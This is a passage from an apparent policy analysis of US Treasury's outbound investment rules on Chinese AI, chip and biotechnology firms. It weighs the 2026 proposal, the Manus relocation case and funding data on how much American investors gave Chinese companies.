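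Biotechnology was a bigger surprise. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to start by requiring reports so it could learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few niches with clear military uses. Instead, the draft bans most of the field, largely without technical limits. WilmerHale's summary of the banned activities includes using a biological system to produce a vaccine, so an ordinary Chinese vaccine maker would apparently be covered.

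These bans would also reduce the information Treasury receives. If AI investments were banned outright, notifications about them should mostly stop. Treasury received about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments in roughly 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is fewer than 60 a year, far below its early estimate of 318 covered deals, though the estimate included prohibited ones. Scissors, Kilcrease and Bauerle Danzman had all complained that the government knew too little about where American money was going.

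The proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude stock purchases, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). That threshold is low enough to cover quite small deals. In July 2026, Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. The proposal would make a deal like that illegal even if the company reported it.

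### Manus and the new control test

Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably broadened its definition of a Chinese company because of Manus, an AI start-up whose software agents carry out tasks such as market research and coding. The Chinese company Butterfly Effect developed Manus, and in May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for it. Manus then closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore, where its parent company re-incorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around US investment restrictions.

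Treasury reviewed Benchmark's investment but, according to Rhodium Group, struggled to justify the review once Manus was a Singaporean company. The 2025 rule is based mainly on where a company is and who owns it. Founders can change both by moving the company and selling shares to foreign investors until Chinese owners hold less than half, and they can still run it.

The proposal closes much of this gap. It counts a company as Chinese if a Chinese person has the power to steer its management, through voting shares, a contract or any other means, or if its main business activities are in China, wherever its formal headquarters may be. A start-up with a Singapore address and a Chinese citizen in charge would probably still count. The same test would cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

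Later events give some support to this approach, because they showed that moving to Singapore had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities investigated and ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August 2026 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (ChinaTechNews.com, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). A Singaporean minister said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

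But the case also supports Chorzempa and McHenry's argument. Beijing evidently thought China would lose something valuable if an American company owned Manus. Meta was buying the whole company, which is very different from Benchmark taking a stake, but the deal is a reminder that American investment can move technology and talent out of China as well as into it.

### The Hangzhou fund again

Consider again the venture fund that wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private chatbot developer in Hangzhou. Under the 2025 rule, the answer depends on the company's largest model. Under the proposal, it doesn't:

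| Largest model | Training operations | 2025 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10²² | No duty | Banned |
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Report | Banned |
| 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned |

The proposal would most affect the smallest developer, which can now take the fund's money without anyone filing a form. It would change nothing for the developer of the largest model, presumably the one that worries the government most. A developer could not avoid the restrictions by moving to Singapore if its Chinese founders still ran it.

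The new rule would at least be easier to apply, because the fund's lawyers would no longer have to count computing operations or ask whether the developer had trained its model on the outputs of a bigger one. They would have to determine who really directs the company, which may be harder for a start-up outside China than for one in Hangzhou.

### Chorzempa's forecast and the costs he feared

Chorzempa correctly predicted more tightening, although the forecast was not very risky. Members of both parties already wanted a broader programme in 2023, and he did not specify in his title when or how far the restrictions would tighten.

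Treasury and Congress tightened the rules on private deals but loosened some on public markets, such as those for banks that underwrite share sales. Pottinger and Scissors got the wider range of sectors they wanted, and Pottinger got bans instead of reporting requirements, but neither has persuaded Treasury to cover ordinary purchases of listed shares. That exception would limit financial decoupling even under the proposal.

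His worries about other countries look more serious now. An American executive at a European firm would have to report to Treasury any notifiable deal they direct, even though the firm itself would not. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate recusals and warns that foreign firms may start to see Americans as liabilities. Kilcrease, who favoured stronger rules on AI, had also advised Treasury to limit the rules' reach abroad and work through allies instead.

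The drawback is clearest in biotechnology. American drug companies look to Chinese firms for new medicines, and the proposal could stop them from investing in those firms while European competitors kept investing. The Chinese firms would still get money, and the American companies would lose some access to their research. Rhodium Group expects the US government to respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions. If they did, the ban would be harder to get around, but Washington would be asking them to give up business in a field where it has hardly begun to define the security risk.

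## Evidence on what US investors give Chinese firms

Chorzempa said in the ChinaTalk interview that he didn't know how indispensable American venture capital is to Chinese firms in sensitive sectors. A fair amount of data exists on the money US investors provide, but very little on the advice, contacts and reputation that Treasury worries about most.

### How much of the money was American

Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, lists 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17 percent. Chinese investors alone made 92 percent of the investments in which no American took part.

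The 401 deals make up a much bigger share in dollars. They raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in those years. That figure includes all the money from every funding round that an American joined, because the data don't show how much each investor paid. If a start-up raised $5 million from a fund in California and $95 million from funds in Beijing, the full $100 million would be counted. The true American share could be anything from almost nothing to 37 percent.

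CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a commentary from the think tank where Kilcrease works, says that 243 US investors funded 474 Chinese AI companies "with $40.29 billion" through 760 deals between 2015 and 2023. That sum is so close to Crunchbase's that it is probably also a total of whole rounds, including money from other investors. CNAS covers a longer period and nearly twice as many deals, so either the two counts use different methods or most of the extra deals have no known price. For semiconductors, CNAS gives only the number of deals involving US firms, which was 58 between 2017 and 2020.

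Rounds with an American investor were also much larger on average:

| Chinese AI companies, 2015–2021 | Deals with an American investor | Other deals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 401 | 1,898 |
| Total raised | $40.2 billion | about $70 billion |
| Average | about $100 million | about $37 million |

A few very large funding rounds could account for much of this gap. Americans may also have picked companies that were already doing well, or their involvement may have attracted other investors. Schneider's point that the most sought-after firms kept taking American money fits either of the last two explanations.

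About 91 percent of the American deals were at venture capital stages, which include the first outside money a company raises. McHenry claimed that American venture investment in China went mostly to later-stage companies. Both can be true if he was counting dollars rather than deals, since one late round can be worth a hundred early ones. Early investors tend to be the most involved in running a company, so the Americans had many chances to give useful help, whether or not they did.

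### What five firms' own records add

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party came closer to measuring the American money itself. It spent six months reviewing documents on hundreds of investments by Sequoia Capital, Qualcomm Ventures, Walden International, GSR Ventures and GGV Capital. According to its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings on American Venture Capital* (2024), the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that the committee considered harmful, including more than $1.9 billion in AI companies and $1 billion in over 150 semiconductor companies. Rhodium Group credits the committee with being the catalyst for the COINS Act.

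These figures come from the five firms and show what they invested, which makes them a useful check on the Crunchbase total. The $1.9 billion is less than 5 percent of the $40.2 billion, even though the committee had picked five of the top American venture firms in the field. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies or years, but the American share of the money was probably well below 37 percent, unless big investors outside this group put in far more.

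The amounts were also uneven. Sequoia alone put over $1 billion into ByteDance, which is best known for its video app TikTok. If the committee counted ByteDance as an AI company, that investment makes up roughly half of its AI total. The semiconductor investment averages less than $7 million per company, which could fund a small chip designer for a while but wouldn't pay for much of a factory.

None of these totals shows that Chinese companies depended on American investors, because the totals don't measure what the companies would have done without them. Suppose a start-up needs $20 million. An American fund offers the money for 10 percent of the company, and the best Chinese offer is the same amount for 11 percent. The start-up takes the American offer, but if the American fund had been banned, the founders would have given up one more percentage point and carried on as before. If the start-up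 had received no other offer, it would have closed without the American money, but the total for American investment would still be $20 million.

The committee asked whether China could have built world-class AI and semiconductor sectors without the American investments. It didn't answer, but its better argument doesn't depend on this. The committee said the five firms had put over $130 million into AI companies that the US government had blacklisted over human rights abuses. It also said American venture firms had backed 4Paradigm, which the committee accused of creating AI for the Chinese military's autonomous weapons. Americans may reasonably refuse to profit from such companies even if someone else would fund them. But this reason for banning investment in companies that do these things doesn't obviously extend to a start-up selling chatbots to businesses.

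### American funding fell before the rule took effect

S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) reports that the total value of funding rounds in mainland China that included US venture investors fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, while the number of deals fell from 216 to 116. These are again totals for whole rounds, and they cover every sector, from clothing to chips.

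One deal distorts the picture. Nanjing Xiyin E-Commerce, a clothing company, raised $2 billion in 2023, about half of that year's total. The investors included two American firms, but also Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and Sequoia's Chinese arm, now called HongShan. S&P's sector shares make it possible to work out how much difference this deal makes:

| Rounds with US venture investors | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
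|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | $8.26 billion | $3.93 billion | −52% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | about $3.3 billion | $0.65 billion | −80% |
| All other sectors | about $5.0 billion | about $3.3 billion | −34% |
| All other sectors, without the $2 billion clothing deal | about $5.0 billion | about $1.3 billion | −74% |

It is hard to see a clear effect of the technology restrictions in these data, because a single clothing deal changes the comparison so much. Technology fell much further than the other sectors when the deal is included, as one would expect if investors were backing away from the sectors Biden had named, but only slightly further when it is excluded. The last row isn't a fair estimate of the underlying trend, though, because there may have been similarly large deals in 2022.

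The rule's bans didn't apply until January 2025, so they can't have blocked any deals in 2023, but investors could have reacted to them in advance. Benson said the order had seemed imminent since October 2022, and Biden signed it in August 2023. A venture fund that buys into a start-up usually expects to hold the shares for years and to invest more later. If it thinks the government will soon ban further investment, it has good reason not to invest at all.

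S&P lists US investment restrictions and worsening relations between the two countries among the causes of the fall. Alison Adams of the consulting firm Meketa told S&P that American subsidies had made investing in the United States and friendly countries more attractive, and that Beijing's funding of its own industries put American investors off. The decline began before 2023, which was the second year in a row that both the value and the number of deals fell.

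Estimates of the rule's effect therefore depend heavily on the starting year. Comparing 2025 with 2022 blames the rule for a fall that mostly happened before it existed, while comparing 2025 with 2024 misses any investors who left early because they expected the rule. Investment was already low by early 2024, with only 21 deals worth $280 million in the first quarter.

A better test would compare American investors with European ones backing the same kinds of Chinese companies. Both groups faced the same Chinese economy and government policies, but only the Americans faced the US rule. If American investment fell much further than European investment, US policy would be the likely reason. It would still be hard to separate the rule's effect from those of export controls and pressure from Congress, which was investigating some of the largest investors at the time. The test would also require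 the amount each investor paid, which the data on funding rounds don't include.

In January, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden predicted in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* that Congress's passage of the COINS Act would have no major impact on US outbound investment. Nine months later, Treasury proposed banning investment in nearly all Chinese AI developers.

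### What Treasury has learned since 2025

The rule was supposed to produce better data. According to the U.S. Treasury, the roughly 100 notifications so far came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. That is about 57 a year, which happens to match the average annual number of American AI deals in the Crunchbase data for 2015 to 2021.

The notifications don't show that investment has held up. They include semiconductor deals, and two Americans who join the same round may each have to file. They leave out banned deals, deals with AI companies whose models are too small to trigger the rule, and deals that investors should have reported but didn't.

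One such deal led to Treasury's first fine under the programme, in July 2026. Treasury fined Amidi, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Amidi is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Californian company that invests in start-ups and connects them with large corporations. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company.

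According to a Taiwanese news report, 方's *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (2026), Treasury found the deal through routine monitoring and did not explain how it set the fine at $200,000. The fine was more than twice the investment and a little over half the maximum for a deal this small. The case shows that Treasury will pursue small violations, but not how many others it has missed.

Compliance costs are also uncertain. Treasury estimated in 2024 that compliance would cost $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year across 318 deals, or about $13,000 to $29,000 per deal. That is trivial for a $20 million investment, but it would be 14 to 31 percent of an investment the size of Amidi's. Fixed costs this high could deter small early investments, including legal ones, and the abandoned deals would not appear in any notifications.

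WilmerHale expects the 2026 proposal to increase compliance work for investors, funds and financial institutions. Jason Chipman, who co-wrote the firm's analysis, told the Associated Press that the rule would require "more substantial compliance programs". These statements amount to one opinion from a firm that sells compliance advice, but it is plausible. Investors would have to check biotechnology companies for the first time, though the flat ban on AI would save them some work.

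The government may spend far more on the programme than investors do. Congress authorised $150 million a year for it in the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*. That is at least 16 times Treasury's 2024 estimate of investors' direct costs, although agencies don't always receive or spend the full amount Congress authorises.

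There seems to be no good public breakdown of who currently funds Chinese AI and semiconductor companies. The older data and S&P's account both point to Chinese investors and the Chinese state. The evidence on American money since 2025 is mostly single cases, such as Benchmark's investment in Manus. Treasury could help by publishing more of the information it receives. The Investment Company Institute, which represents American fund managers, asked it to release anonymised notifications and regular summary reports, according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. The institute's aim was to make compliance easier, but these releases would be just as useful to researchers, especially if they included the size of each investment.

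### Advice, contacts and reputation

Funding data mostly support Chorzempa's view that Chinese companies could replace American capital. They provide much less evidence about the intangible benefits that investors bring. In its 2024 rule, the US Treasury Department reasoned that an American with no money in a company "likely lacks the opportunity or incentive" to provide those benefits. That is a sensible guess about how investors behave, but it doesn't show that their help makes Chinese companies more successful.

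The Select Committee went further and called know-how and networks the greatest assets that venture capitalists offer. It said the five firms had given Chinese companies expertise, global networks, reputation and access to talent, but its summary has no figures for these benefits. Investigators had the firms' documents and might have been able to count how many engineers, customers or later investors a company had found through its American backer. Even a rough count for twenty companies would have been better evidence of intangible benefits than another dollar total.

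Researchers could also compare Chinese start-ups that took American money with similar ones that didn't, and see which hired more engineers or raised their next funding round sooner. But similar start-ups are hard to find. American investors joined much larger rounds, so the companies they backed were probably stronger to begin with and would have done better even without American money.

Sequoia's split could also help show what US investors give Chinese firms. The firm turned its Chinese arm into an independent company, HongShan, which went on investing in China. Start-ups that HongShan has backed since the split should do worse than earlier ones if the American connection helped, but about as well if the skill of the Chinese partners mattered instead. This is close to Chorzempa's comparison between an American investor and a Chinese one who learned the trade at an American firm. The test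 would be imperfect, because funding became scarce at around the same time and HongShan presumably kept many of its old contacts.

A Chinese investor with the right experience can replace a US investor's advice on hiring or strategy, but would probably find it harder to introduce a start-up to American customers or make it look respectable to foreign shareholders. The committee said Sequoia's money helped ByteDance expand overseas, and an American firm may well have had an advantage in helping it do so.

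But the companies that worry Washington most have the least use for that kind of help. A chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military, or an AI company on a US blacklist, won't find many American customers no matter who sits on its board. The chipmaker might still benefit from an American who knows how to run a chip factory, as Kilcrease argued. Nobody seems to have measured how often such companies get this kind of advice from American investors, or how often they could have got it elsewhere.
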